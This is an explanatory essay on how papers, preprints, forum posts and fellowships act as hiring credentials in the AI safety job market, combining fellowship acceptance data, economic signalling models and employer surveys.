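# Research output as a hiring credential in the AI safety job market

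## How research output became a hiring credential in AI safety

AI safety is technical research and policy work that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field has about 1,100 full-time workers, roughly 600 of them technical, up from 400 in total in 2022. This is probably an undercount, since it leaves out many Chinese groups, but the field would be small even at twice that size.

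People who want to work in AI safety can rarely point to a career in the field, because the field is so new. Instead, they point to research output, which is anything public they have produced by doing research, such as a conference paper, a preprint, a forum post, a code repository or a fellowship report. Employers use this output to decide whom to interview and hire, and newcomers know this.

### Who hires, and for what

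The best-known employers are AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, where safety work includes two different jobs. Research staff try out new ideas. Implementation staff build those ideas into products, where a fix for harmful answers must not make the model worse at coding or following instructions. In late 2025 MATS, a large AI safety research fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that the companies fill implementation jobs largely with their own engineers, who already know the systems. A newcomer with a paper is therefore competing mostly for the research jobs.

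Nonprofits and government institutes hire for similar research. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, a call for applications to another fellowship, names several employers that hired from the fellowship's first cohort. Besides the three companies, they include the nonprofits Redwood Research and METR, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Think tanks hire for governance work, much of which is explaining technical matters to non-experts in meetings, memos and briefs. The field also needs operations staff, programme managers and grantmakers, though employers can learn much less from a research paper about how someone would do in those jobs.

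Employers in AI safety rely less on degrees and job titles than employers in older professions do. Candidates come from physics, mathematics, cybersecurity and policy, and a physics doctorate does not show whether its holder can choose a sensible experiment on a language model. A title from an organisation that opened two years ago has no settled meaning. Anthropic tells applicants to its fellowship that they do not need a PhD, machine learning experience or published papers. Professors' references also carry little weight because, according to the write-up of the MATS interviews, "every professor says their students are brilliant". Government is a partial exception, since some posts require a law or policy degree, a particular citizenship or a security clearance.

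In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant recalls that mentors asked mostly about two research projects, one on making models unlearn dangerous knowledge and one on testing how well models act on their own. They asked little about the applicant's software engineering jobs or survey paper on AI deception. The applicant concluded that research close to the mentor's own interests counted for far more than anything else. This is one person's impression of one round, but it suggests that having written a paper is not enough by itself.

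Employers in AI safety mostly can't hire on a hunch and train people afterwards. People interviewed by MATS described a shortage of senior researchers, each of whom can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops. Organisations therefore look for people who already need little guidance, but they can't judge that ability from a CV.

Employers have to rely on signals, which are things they can observe that are correlated with abilities they cannot observe. A finished paper and a supervisor's praise are both signals of research ability. A credential is a signal that employers recognise and that a candidate can use in one application after another. A paper is easy to reuse in this way, while praise helps only with employers who know and trust the person giving it, though those employers may value it more than a publication. A signal is also more useful if it is legible,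 meaning that an outsider with little time can recognise and assess it. "First author, NeurIPS main conference" is legible to anyone who knows that NeurIPS is a leading machine learning conference. Six months of careful thought that ended in abandoning a bad idea is not legible, however much the person learned.

### What a candidate can show

Papers vary in how much review they receive. Main-conference papers have passed peer review, workshop papers have usually passed a lighter version of it, and preprints can go online with none. Forum posts, mostly on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum, need no editor's approval and can appear the day the author finishes them. Readers comment and vote on them in public. A third kind of output is code, which includes tools, benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks for models) and replications of other people's results. Governance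 candidates have policy briefs and essays.

SPAR's *Advice for applying* shows how early people start building such a record. SPAR is a part-time, remote programme that pairs newcomers with mentors for about three months, and many people use it to try research for the first time. Yet the guide advises technical applicants to strengthen their applications with independent research, suggesting paper replications as a start, and to work through ARENA, a technical training curriculum. It advises policy applicants to collect writing samples, perhaps by writing a class paper on an AI topic or starting a blog.

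Fellowships produce most of this research output. Fellows at Pivotal, a nine-week programme in London, usually write a paper or policy brief, and often blog posts too. More than 65% of Anthropic's fellows have published work from their four-month fellowships, and some have released open-source code for tracing the steps a language model takes towards an answer.

### From course to fellowship to job

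The usual route starts with an introductory course. MATS (2026) describes its ideal applicant as someone who knows the field about as well as a graduate of the courses run by BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, and who also has research experience, generally at postgraduate level for technical work. Many people get some of that experience through part-time projects like those run by SPAR. The next step is a full-time fellowship, in which newcomers spend a few months on a research project under a mentor. This may then lead to a job. Some people take a less direct route. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships, found that over 10% went on to a second fellowship.

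MATS, now short for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, is the programme that comes up most often. Each cohort places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors, many of whom come from the companies, nonprofits and institutes that hire. The next round runs for twelve weeks from January 2027 in Berkeley and London. MATS pays a stipend of $6,400 a month, covers housing and travel, and gives technical fellows up to $16,000 a month for computing. It counts 631 alumni and more than 215 publications. Fellows traditionally write a research plan midway through and present their results at a final symposium. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, about 80% of fellows who apply for a six- or twelve-month extension get one, provided they have a strong project and their mentor's endorsement.

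This arrangement gives an employer a piece of work to read and a mentor who has watched the candidate for months. Some programmes openly advertise the work as a credential. LASR Labs, a thirteen-week programme in London, promises to help people into jobs by giving them a published result and evidence that they can do research. SPAR tells mentors and mentees that their work will serve as "a strong signal for future opportunities", and it ends each round with a demo day that AI safety organisations attend. MATS, at least officially, takes the opposite position, advising people who mainly want "an academic credential or resume signal" to reconsider applying.

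Despite that advice, the name still works as a credential. SPAR typically looks for mentors with research experience equal to that of "a late PhD student or a MATS scholar". An organiser can now treat a few months in a fellowship, like several years of doctoral study, as a sign of competence without reading any of the person's work.

### How many people apply

For summer 2026, 2,203 people applied to MATS, about twice the 2025 estimate of the whole field's workforce. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports how far they got. Pivotal's organisers forecast their fellowship's acceptance rate in *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, and SPAR publishes its rates in its advice to applicants.

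| Programme and round | Share accepted | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2022 | 33% | first round with open applications |
| MATS, summer 2025 | 4.3% | all first-stage applicants; about 7% of those who completed every stage |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 5.7% | 126 offers to 2,203 applicants |
| Pivotal | about 3.5% | organisers' forecast |
| SPAR, autumn 2025 | 13%, 20% or 33% | for people who applied to 1–2, 3–5 or 6–10 projects |

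Competition at MATS is much stiffer than in 2022, but it did not increase between the last two summers in the table. The Pivotal organiser who wrote the piece guesses that acceptance rates across the field have held roughly steady for about two years, because the number of places has grown along with applications. Pivotal, for example, went from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025.

A single programme's acceptance rate also overstates how hard it is to get in somewhere, since the same people apply to many programmes. The SPAR figures suggest this, though people who send ten applications may be stronger or keener than people who send one. Averages also hide a lot of variation. The most popular SPAR project that autumn drew 249 applications and the least popular drew five. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), an applicant's account, gives an overall SPAR acceptance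 rate of around 18%. The applicant was first rejected from every project and got a place only after two mentors wrote to ask what had happened.

Numbers like these change who does the reading. In the summer 2026 round at MATS, a language model screened the first-stage applications, and 212 people went no further. A language model then graded the remaining applicants against rubrics, and another 1,187 dropped out at that point. So nearly two thirds of the applicants had left before any mentor's group reviewed them. For the track on experimental research, by far the largest, MATS combined the grades like this:

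score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution was half machine learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. Software engineering therefore carried about a tenth of the total weight (0.35 × 0.30 = 0.105), while research skills carried half. MATS counted the research grade in full if the applicant's experience directly matched the mentors' areas, but multiplied it by 0.85 for adjacent work and by 0.60 for distant work. For distant work, this cut the grade's weight from 0.50 to 0.30. There is a sensible case for the adjustment, since relevant experience presumably helps on a twelve-week project. It also gives prospective applicants a good reason to do research close to what the mentors already work on.

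### Three reasons for doing a project

Newcomers do research projects to learn, to get a job, and to have an impact, meaning to find out something that makes AI safer. Most have all three goals at once, and the goals are often compatible, but they can conflict.

How a research project ranks against the alternatives depends on whether the researcher wants a job, impact or learning. A software engineer with three months free might consider three projects: replicating a published method for detecting when a model is lying, building a benchmark for some kind of bad behaviour and submitting it to a workshop, or investigating whether a popular scheme for supervising AI systems would still work once the systems become more capable than their supervisors. The benchmark is the best of the three for getting a job, because it yields a paper with a name and a results table that a recruiter can take in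 within a minute. For impact, it might come second to the supervision question, where a good answer would matter more, though she may well not find one. It comes last for learning, because she would spend most of the three months writing and cleaning test items, whereas the replication would let her check each step against a known result. Someone else might rank the projects differently.

Distortion is the difference between the research a person does to get hired and the research the same person would do for learning or impact. It occurs here if she would have chosen the supervision question on its merits but builds the benchmark because employers will notice it. Distortion is not necessarily bad, since a newcomer may have a poor sense of what matters and an employer's preferences could lead her to something better. It is also hard to detect, because her finished benchmark looks the same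 whether she built it for recruiters or because she found the problem interesting. Nobody has yet measured distortion in AI safety directly.

That leaves two questions. The first is how well an employer can predict an applicant's later research from a paper, a post or a fellowship. The second is how seeking these credentials changes the research people choose and the way they carry it out. Answering one question does not settle the other. Papers could predict performance well even if pursuing them drew many newcomers into the wrong projects, and a credential that predicts almost nothing would do little harm to research if people were going to do the same work anyway.

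## What signalling theory predicts about papers and project choice

Since the 1970s, economists have modelled hiring as a problem in which employers can't directly observe a candidate's ability. Their models show when an employer can learn something from a paper, and when wanting a job changes which project a candidate picks. They can't give the size of either effect in AI safety because nobody has estimated the costs and rewards involved, so the worked examples here use invented numbers.

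### When one paper is enough

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, described an employer who can't tell how productive applicants will be until some time after hiring them, and so has to judge them by their visible attributes. Applicants can't change some of these, such as age, but they can spend money, time or effort to acquire others, such as education. Spence used the word "signal" only for attributes that applicants can change, and papers fit this definition.

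A signal can distinguish between applicants only if it is less of a burden, in money, time or unpleasantness, for able people than for less able people. If the burden is the same for everyone, any reward that tempts able people to send the signal will tempt the others as well.

Suppose a job is worth four months of effort to anyone who gets it. An able candidate needs two months to write a paper and a less able candidate needs six. If employers hire anyone with one paper, the able candidate comes out two months ahead by writing it, while the less able candidate would end up two months behind. So the able write papers, the less able don't, and employers who took a paper as a sign of ability turn out to be right. Economists call this a separating equilibrium, a stable state in which able and less able candidates behave differently, so that employers can tell them apart by the signal. For a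 job worth J, a requirement of n papers separates the candidates when

n × (able candidate's cost) < J < n × (less able candidate's cost)

One paper meets the condition here, since 2 < 4 < 6. Two papers don't, because writing them would use up everything an able candidate gains from the job.

In Spence's example, workers are worth either 1 or 2 to an employer. A level of education y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive workers y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers don't get that much education if 2 − y* < 1, and the more productive workers do if 2 − y*/2 > 1, so any y* between 1 and 2 separates the two groups perfectly. An employer who asks for 1.9 therefore learns nothing more than one who asks for 1.1, though meeting the requirement costs the more productive workers 0.95 instead of 0.55. AI safety employers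 could similarly come to expect two first-author papers where one would do.

Signalling can even leave everyone worse off. If half of Spence's workers are less productive and half are more productive, and nobody signals, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. With signalling, the less productive workers get 1 and the more productive get 2 minus a signalling cost of more than 0.5, leaving them with less than 1.5. The more productive workers can come out ahead if they are a minority, because the average wage they give up is then lower. Strong applicants to a popular fellowship may well be in this position.

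Spence also found that a hiring requirement can be stable even if it conveys no information. Suppose an employer assumes that anyone without a certain qualification is unproductive, and the qualification is easy enough that everybody gets it. Its holders are then no more productive than average, and the employer never meets anyone without it who could prove the assumption wrong. An AI safety organisation that interviews only people with papers has a similar problem, because it can't find out how those without would have done.

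### When AI makes papers cheaper

Now suppose AI tools cut the time needed to write a paper to one month for the able candidate and two months for the less able one. One paper no longer separates them, because the less able candidate also gains by writing it. With two papers, the less able candidate breaks even. Three papers deter the less able candidate, who would have to spend six months to get a job worth four. The able candidate now spends three months instead of two, although each paper takes half as long as before. Employers have to read three times as many papers to get the same information.

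The harm comes from the narrower gap between the candidates. Before AI, a paper took the less able candidate three times as long as the abler one, and now it takes twice as long. If AI had halved both times, to one month and three, employers would need to require two papers, and the abler candidate would spend two months on them, as before. If AI had cut the abler candidate's time to half a month and the other's to three months, two papers would take the abler candidate only one month. If AI had made the times equal, employers could not tell the candidates apart by how many papers they had.

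It matters, then, whom AI helps most, and the evidence from other markets is mixed. *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (Pal and Park, 2026) cites Cowgill and colleagues, who found that applicants' use of AI can make screening for jobs and startup investments either more or less accurate, depending on the circumstances. It also cites Galdin and Silbert, who fitted a model to data from an online labour platform. In that model, employers get worse at spotting able workers once AI makes written applications uninformative.

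Another drawback of papers as signals is that they come in whole units, which Spence showed can be enough to prevent separation. If a paper took able candidates three months and less able ones three and a half, then for the same job, one paper would be too few to deter the less able, but two would be more than the able were willing to write. Smaller pieces of work, such as a forum post or a replication, might help employers make finer distinctions.

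In Spence's model, employers hire everyone who qualifies, but fellowships have a fixed number of places. Wang (2025), in *Hope, Signals, and Silicon*, models a market closer to this, in which research assistants work for professors in the hope of a strong recommendation and a place on a doctoral programme. When AI makes all the assistants more productive, more strong applications compete for the same places. Any given achievement then brings a smaller chance of admission, and the assistants can end up worse off despite producing more. MATS has far more applicants than places, so Wang's model probably describes it better than Spence's. Wang also describes "effort laundering", in which an assistant uses AI to produce polished routine work with little thought. Professors learn less about the assistant from such work, so their credible recommendations come to depend on creative contributions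 they have watched the assistant make.

Employers could also respond by asking for better papers instead of more of them. *The Publication Choice Problem* (Wang, Wu and Xu, 2025) models established researchers who divide limited time between more and less selective venues. In equilibrium, researchers with more impact publish more papers at the best venue, but not always more papers in total. This result depends on an assumption much like Spence's, that weaker researchers are at a greater disadvantage at more selective venues. If that also holds for newcomers, and conference reviewers can still recognise good work, an employer learns more from one paper at a leading conference than from three preprints.

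### Career concerns and work that nobody measures

In Spence's model, applicants know their own ability, but many newcomers to research don't. *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmström, 1999) offers a model that suits them better, in which a person's ability becomes clear gradually through their performance. Good work today raises other people's estimate of that ability, which raises the person's future pay even though no contract rewards particular results. This gives people a reason to make today's work look better by means that employers can't see.

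Suppose employers expect applicants to spend several weeks polishing a paper, and think this makes it look two points better. They will judge an applicant whose paper looks like a 9 to be a 7. An applicant of the same ability who skips the polishing will have a paper that looks like a 7, and employers will judge them to be a 5. Applicants therefore have to polish their papers even though doing so doesn't mislead employers. The same reasoning applies to AI assistance once employers assume that everyone uses it.

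Holmström concluded that career motives can help or hurt, depending on how closely the person's interest in their reputation aligns with the firm's interests. A newcomer who spends an extra two weeks checking a surprising result may gain a reputation for care and also produce better research, while spending that time on the paper's figures would mostly help their reputation.

The pressure should be greatest on newcomers. Gibbons and Murphy (1992) point out in *Optimal Incentive Contracts in the Presence of Career Concerns* that career concerns are stronger the further a worker is from retirement, because a better reputation has more time to benefit them. Most fellows and applicants are at the start of their research careers.

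Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) considers a worker who divides attention between several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, a stronger reward for the measured ones draws effort away from the rest, so the employer may do better with a weak reward or a flat salary. If doing one task made another easier, rewarding the first could help both.

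In a twelve-week fellowship, most tasks compete for time. A future employer will see how many experiments are in the paper, but probably not whether the fellow spent a week trying to prove the main result wrong. A fellow who uses that week to run two more experiments instead will have a more impressive paper, but its main result will be less trustworthy. This is one way a measure can become less informative once people gain by scoring well on it, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

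### Choosing between two projects

The software engineer with three months free faces the same conflict when she picks a project. Call the question about supervising more capable AI systems project A, and the benchmark project B. Suppose that project A is worth 10 to her as research, after allowing for the chance that it fails, and has a 30% chance of producing a visible result. Project B is worth 4 and has a 90% chance. She gets a job worth J if she has a visible result to show, so the projects are worth

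A: 10 + 0.3J

B: 4 + 0.9J

She prefers project B when 0.6J exceeds 6, or when J exceeds 10. If the job is worth 8 to her, project A has the higher total value, at 12.4 compared with 11.2. If the job is worth 15, project B has the higher total, at 17.5 compared with 14.5, and the distortion reduces the research value by 6 units. She values the research equally in both cases, so choosing B doesn't mean she has become cynical. The job may just be worth more to her because she has less in savings, or a visa that is about to run out.

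Employers can raise the threshold by giving credit for a well-documented null result, meaning a careful account of something that didn't work. If they give half credit, project A earns 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65 of the job's value on average, and project B earns 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. The gap shrinks from 0.6 to 0.3, so she switches to project B only if J exceeds 20. In general, if employers give a share k of full credit, the threshold is 10/(1 − k), and with full credit she would never switch.

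Employers themselves also benefit from taking difficulty into account. Suppose able candidates succeed at project A 30% of the time and less able ones 5% of the time, while for project B the figures are 90% and 80%. A success at project A should then multiply an employer's odds that the candidate is able by 6 (0.30/0.05), and a success at project B by only 1.125 (0.90/0.80). An employer that gives equal credit for both encourages candidates to choose project B, from which it learns less about their ability.

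If employers give credit for null results but can't tell an ambitious project that failed from one that was never going to work, they will reward both. In *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind*, Jagadeesan and Viviano (2025) study a related problem for journals, where researchers weigh the chance of publication against the cost of a study. A journal could remove the temptation to manipulate results by accepting studies on their design alone, but it would then publish many findings that change nobody's decisions. Jagadeesan and Viviano conclude that accepting studies this way is generally not the best rule. They also find that when accurate studies are expensive enough, a journal may do better to encourage cheaper, less accurate ones.

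Their objection to publishing dull results is weaker in hiring. A journal's readers want to learn about the world, while an employer reading a null result wants to learn about the person who wrote it, and how they worked out what went wrong can show a lot. But a fellowship with thousands of applications has little time for that reading. Jagadeesan and Viviano's warning about cut-offs does apply to hiring. When publication depends on a result reaching a threshold, researchers who fall just short have a reason to adjust the analysis until it passes. So the prospect of a job can affect how someone carries out a project as well as which one they choose.

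The example may overstate the damage, since it covers only one choice. The engineer could build the benchmark now and turn to the supervision question after someone hires her. The field would then lose three months of her better work, or more if the benchmark gets her a job building benchmarks.

### A hiring game with AI-written papers

Pal and Park's model of academic hiring combines hidden ability, a choice of how to work and AI-written papers. It mainly covers mathematics and the theoretical sciences, where people can now use AI to get strong results without understanding their field in depth.

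Applicants have high, medium or low potential, in shares π_H, π_M and π_L. Those with high or medium potential choose between deep study, which always leads to understanding, and shallow study with AI, which never does. High-potential applicants produce many papers either way, but medium-potential applicants do so only if they choose shallow study. Low-potential applicants have no choice, and they produce few papers and gain no understanding.

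Recruiters see whether an applicant has many papers or few, and whether the applicant passes a test of understanding, such as an interview. Applicants who understand their field always pass, while those who lack that understanding fail with probability τ and otherwise pass by luck. A higher τ means a more accurate test.

A job is worth W to an applicant. Deep study reduces a high-potential applicant's payoff by δ_H and a medium-potential applicant's by δ_M, where δ_H < δ_M < W. Shallow study doesn't reduce either applicant's payoff. A recruiter who hires someone gets A if the person has many papers, plus B if the person understands the field. A recruiter who rejects someone gets r, the value of whatever else the recruiter could do with the post.

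Pal and Park look for patterns in which nobody can gain by changing their behaviour alone, and in which recruiters' beliefs match what applicants actually do. They find five. The conditions depend on how far a recruiter can trust a pass. Write μ₁ for the chance that someone with many papers and a pass really understands, if only high-potential applicants study deeply. Write μ₀ for the same chance for someone with few papers and a pass, if medium-potential applicants study deeply:

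μ₁ = π_H / [π_H + (1 − τ)π_M]

μ₀ = π_M / [π_M + (1 − τ)π_L]

| Pattern | Who studies deeply | Whom recruiters hire | Conditions | Hires who understand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trap | nobody | nobody | A < r | no hires |
| Top-only depth | high potential | many papers and a pass | A < r, B ≥ (r − A)/μ₁, τW ≥ δ_H | 80% |
| General depth | high and medium potential | anyone who passes | A < r, B ≥ r/μ₀, τW ≥ δ_M | 96% |
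| Reverse sorting | medium potential | few papers and a pass | A < r, B ≥ r/μ₀ | 94% |
| Output only | nobody | anyone with many papers | A ≥ r | 0% |

The last column is for τ = 0.9 and an invented pool with 20% high, 50% medium and 30% low potential.

If papers alone make someone worth hiring (A ≥ r), the model has one equilibrium, "output only". Recruiters hire people with many papers even if those people fail the interview, so nobody has a reason to study deeply. A more accurate interview would change nothing, because recruiters ignore the result.

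If A is less than r, recruiters hire only people they believe to have understanding. In the "top-only depth" pattern, a high-potential applicant who studies deeply is sure of a job and gets a payoff of W − δ_H. If the same applicant relies on AI and hopes to pass the interview, the average payoff is (1 − τ)W. Deep study is therefore the better choice when τW is at least δ_H. The average value to the recruiter of an applicant who has many papers and passes the interview, A + μ₁B, must also be at least r. In the "general depth" pattern, medium-potential applicants must also give up their long publication lists, which they will do only if recruiters hire people with few papers who pass.

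In "reverse sorting", recruiters treat a long publication list as a sign of AI use and reject applicants who have one, even if they pass the assessment. High-potential applicants produce many papers whether or not they study deeply, so they gain nothing from deep study. This pattern seems unlikely to last in practice, because applicants could leave some papers off their CVs.

The trap is more worrying, because it can occur whenever A is less than r, however much recruiters value understanding. If nobody studies deeply, everyone who passes the interview was lucky, so recruiters reject them all. An applicant who did study deeply would look just like the lucky ones and be rejected too. A single employer can't fix this by starting to hire people who pass, because at first it would hire only lucky applicants. Pal and Park conclude that employers would have to commit together, in advance, to rewarding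 understanding.

They also simulated applicants and recruiters who copy whoever is doing better and rarely try something new. These populations often settled on shallow study even when deep study could have lasted. When the test caught only half of the applicants who lacked understanding, high-potential applicants rarely studied deeply.

In an extension of the model, high-potential applicants who use AI produce more papers than anyone else and are worth 2A to a recruiter. Recruiters hire them for volume alone once A reaches r/2, half the earlier threshold, and high-potential applicants then stop studying deeply. Even below r/2, deep study tended to die out in the simulations. Recruiters lost nothing by becoming willing to accept very long publication lists while nobody was submitting them, and once enough recruiters had done so by chance, applicants switched to producing them. When Pal and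 Park barred recruiters from accepting such lists, high-potential applicants studied deeply more often than in the basic model. Employers who don't want to hire on volume may therefore gain by saying so before applicants start submitting very long lists.

### What the model implies for interviews

Consider a recruiter in the "top-only depth" pattern, looking at someone with many papers who has just passed the interview. If 20% of applicants have high potential and 50% have medium potential, the chance that this person understands the field is

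τ = 0.6: 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.5

τ = 0.9: 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.8

Without an interview, the chance that an applicant with a long publication list understands their field would be 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. If an interview screens out 60% of applicants who don't understand their field, half of those with long publication lists who pass still don't understand it. If it screens out 90%, this falls to one in five.

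A more accurate interview also gives high-potential applicants more reason to study deeply beforehand. At τ = 0.6, deep study is worthwhile for them only if its burden is at most 60% of the job's value, and at τ = 0.9 the limit is 90%. Applicants act on how accurate they think the interview is, as Pal and Park point out, so a rigorous interview with a reputation for being easy won't encourage anyone to study.

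Employers can combine tests. Two independent interviews that each catch 60% of applicants without understanding would together catch 84%, which raises the recruiter's confidence from 0.5 to about 0.71. The gain is smaller if both interviewers ask about the same well-rehearsed paper. A work test like those MATS sets might do better because the task is new to the applicant, but only if the conditions prevent the applicant from having AI do it.

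Papers can still be a useful filter even when AI makes them easy to produce. With the pool above, recruiters do best in the "general depth" pattern, where they hire anyone who passes. But if 90% of applicants have low potential and the other two groups make up 5% each, then at τ = 0.9 only 53% of those hired in that pattern would understand their field, because so many low-potential applicants pass by luck. If recruiters also require many papers, as in "top-only depth", that share is 91%. Large open application rounds may look more like this second pool. However, the advantage depends on low-potential applicants being unable to produce papers even with AI, which is doubtful in late 2026.

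### Caps on papers and arXiv's quota

Pal and Park discuss several reforms. A summit on doctoral education in mathematics recommended giving less weight to the text of a dissertation and more to in-person assessment and the thesis defence. A working group in theoretical computer science proposed that reviewers read at most three works per applicant, and recommended "chalk talks", in which applicants explain their work at a board. In the model, defences and chalk talks raise τ, which helps recruiters and rewards applicants more for deep study. Limits on the number of papers lower A, the weight recruiters give to output.

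Pal and Park also count the new quota at arXiv, the main preprint server for machine learning, as a limit of this kind. Boboris (2026) announced it in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* as a stopgap while arXiv works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Since 1 October 2026, each submitter may submit up to two papers per calendar month and have up to three under consideration at once. The server received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Gault (2026) reports that arXiv has seen more "thin" papers of narrow scope and more "salami" papers, which split one study into several articles. Authors whose employers count papers would be likely to split studies this way, though people also flood preprint servers for other reasons.

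The quota applies only to whoever submits a paper, not to all its authors, so telescoper (2026), an academic blogger, expects large collaborations to get round it by having members take turns submitting. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, the quota's first month. One month is too short to judge the quota's effect.

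The quota will probably make little difference to AI safety newcomers, few of whom write 24 papers a year. An earlier change may matter more to people outside universities. Since January 2026, new authors have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author, whereas an academic email address used to be enough. Someone working alone therefore depends partly on their contacts even to post a preprint.

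A limit on how many papers an employer reads would change how it hires. Suppose AI again cut the time it takes to write a paper, to half a month for the able candidate and one month for the less able one. Employers would then need five papers to tell the two apart by number alone. An employer who reads only three would have to judge what is in the papers or test the applicants directly. Applicants would spend less time on papers written only to raise their count, but the employer would need a better way to judge applicants.

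### How well the models fit AI safety

The models' basic assumptions about hidden ability and cheaper papers hold in AI safety, but some of the others fit less well.

Pal and Park expect AI to weaken the link between results and understanding most in mathematics and theory. Much AI safety research is experimental, and an experiment takes computing time and someone who notices when the numbers look wrong. These requirements may slow the increase in papers that take little effort, but they won't stop it, since researchers already use AI to write code and design parts of their experiments.

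Papers can also be useful in themselves. In Spence's basic example, education adds nothing to a worker's productivity, so any effort beyond what sorting requires is wasted. But if the third paper an able candidate writes to stand out contains a finding people can use, that effort is not entirely wasted. Their usefulness also makes the "output only" pattern less alarming, because an employer that wants findings and gets good ones from people who rely on AI may be hiring sensibly. Hiring them becomes a problem if the job later requires them to choose the next question or notice that the AI has made a mistake.

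Making a signal can also teach the skill it is supposed to show. Spence accepted that education may be productive, and noted that if it is productive enough, everyone will get it and it may stop working as a signal. *Signaling, Screening, and Information*, a chapter from the National Bureau of Economic Research, presents models in which a worker's productivity can depend on education. In the original example, a paper took the less able candidate six months. If writing it also taught them skills worth three months, they would give up a net three months, and would do so for a job worth four. Employers could no longer tell the candidates apart by one paper, but they would have better candidates to choose from, which might be good for a field short of researchers.

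AI could reduce this benefit. Pal and Park assume that people who rely on AI never gain understanding, and they list this assumption as a limitation of their model. Someone who uses AI to run ten experiments and then puzzles over the results surely learns something, though perhaps less than someone who builds each experiment by hand.

Personal reputation matters more in AI safety than in these models. Spence assumed that applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling. This is true of most newcomers but not of their mentors, who may recommend fellows to the same few employers every year. An employer who knows a mentor's standards can use the mentor's recommendations to compare candidates. These recommendations offer a way out of Pal and Park's trap, because the mentor can tell the employer which applicant really understands the work.

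Finally, the models describe where a market settles after everyone has had time to learn. In Spence's model, employers revise their beliefs as they see how their hires perform. But many AI safety organisations make only a few hires a year, and the effort needed to produce a paper can change substantially between hiring rounds. Some employers may still be judging papers by 2024 standards and giving too much credit for work that has become easy. Others may have overreacted and be dismissing papers that took months of careful thought.

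## What employers say in surveys, interviews and job advertisements

AI safety employers seem to disagree about what they look for in candidates. The people MATS interviewed in late 2025 said that having worked with a candidate, or a trusted colleague's endorsement, gave them much better evidence than publications did. A few months earlier, the leaders surveyed by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and runs a job board, had strongly urged job hunters to publish their work (*Survey results*, 2025). In BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, hiring managers wanted a strong track record, which could mean years of professional experience or "a few impressive projects". In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues at MATS treated a long list of papers as a good way to identify one common kind of researcher.

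| Source | When | Who took part | Method | What the organisation runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yams and colleagues | early 2024 | senior researchers, leaders, funders and policy experts | 31 anonymous interviews of 30 to 120 minutes | the MATS fellowship |
| 80,000 Hours | mid-2025 | 38 people running AI safety organisations | survey | a job board and career advice |
| MATS | late 2025 | hiring managers, research leads and funders | 23 interviews, all by one person | the MATS fellowship |
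| BlueDot | undated | more than ten hiring managers | conversations, condensed into composite job profiles | introductory courses |

None of the four sources gives counts for its main findings, so readers can't tell whether five or twenty of the people MATS interviewed ranked references above publications. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025), a reprint of the 80,000 Hours survey, calls the respondents hiring managers in its headline, but its text describes them as people running organisations, who may not read many applications themselves.

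These findings also rest on employers' own accounts of how they hire, which nobody checked against the people they went on to hire. An employer could sincerely believe that a reference decided the hire when a paper had already determined who was shortlisted. The samples probably overlap, because the field is small and all four groups wanted to hear from its best-known organisations, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between four independent surveys.

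MATS and BlueDot also have an interest in their own conclusions. MATS, itself a fellowship program, concluded that fellowships play a crucial role in hiring, and BlueDot ends its post by recommending its own course, which it says employers see as a strong signal of motivation. The 80,000 Hours survey gives both some outside support. Its respondents mentioned BlueDot's courses most often as a way to build skills, followed by Talos, a European policy fellowship, and then MATS.

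### Why scarce supervision makes employers selective

The MATS report attributes employers' reliance on references to the shortage of supervisors, which can limit hiring even where there is money for it. If a senior researcher can supervise four juniors and one of them needs twice the expected help, the team has room for only two others. A poor hire therefore takes up a colleague's place as well as a salary. Rejecting a good applicant does much less harm when hundreds of others have applied, so it makes sense for the team to reject anyone it has doubts about, even though many of them would have done well.

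The team most needs to know how much help an applicant will need, and a paper is poor evidence of that. A fellow whose mentor chose the question, fixed the experiment and rewrote the introduction can end up with the same paper as a fellow who did all three alone. The mentor knows how much help the fellow had, so a calibrated reference, meaning a recommendation from someone whose standards the employer knows, can be more useful than a publication. This would be true even if papers were excellent evidence of research skill.

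Some large organisations told MATS that they had people free to supervise but couldn't get approval for more posts, so training more mentors wouldn't help them hire.

AI tools may be making employers pickier still. People MATS interviewed said that senior engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while junior engineers often build on it until someone has to rewrite all of it. They expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, and demand for research taste to rise. Research taste is the ability to pick promising questions and decide what to do next without constant guidance. MATS calls it perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to teach.

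The 2024 interview report treats output as more reliable evidence, at least for some people. yams and colleagues sorted researchers into three types. "Iterators" run experiments quickly, usually within an existing research programme. "Connectors" link theory to experiments and open up new directions. "Amplifiers" know enough research to be useful but do their best work managing people and projects. To find the better Iterator of two postdocs with equal time in academia and work of equal quality, the report recommends choosing the one with substantially more papers or code contributions. But most interviewees thought that only long conversations with several experts, usually over weeks, could reliably identify Connectors.

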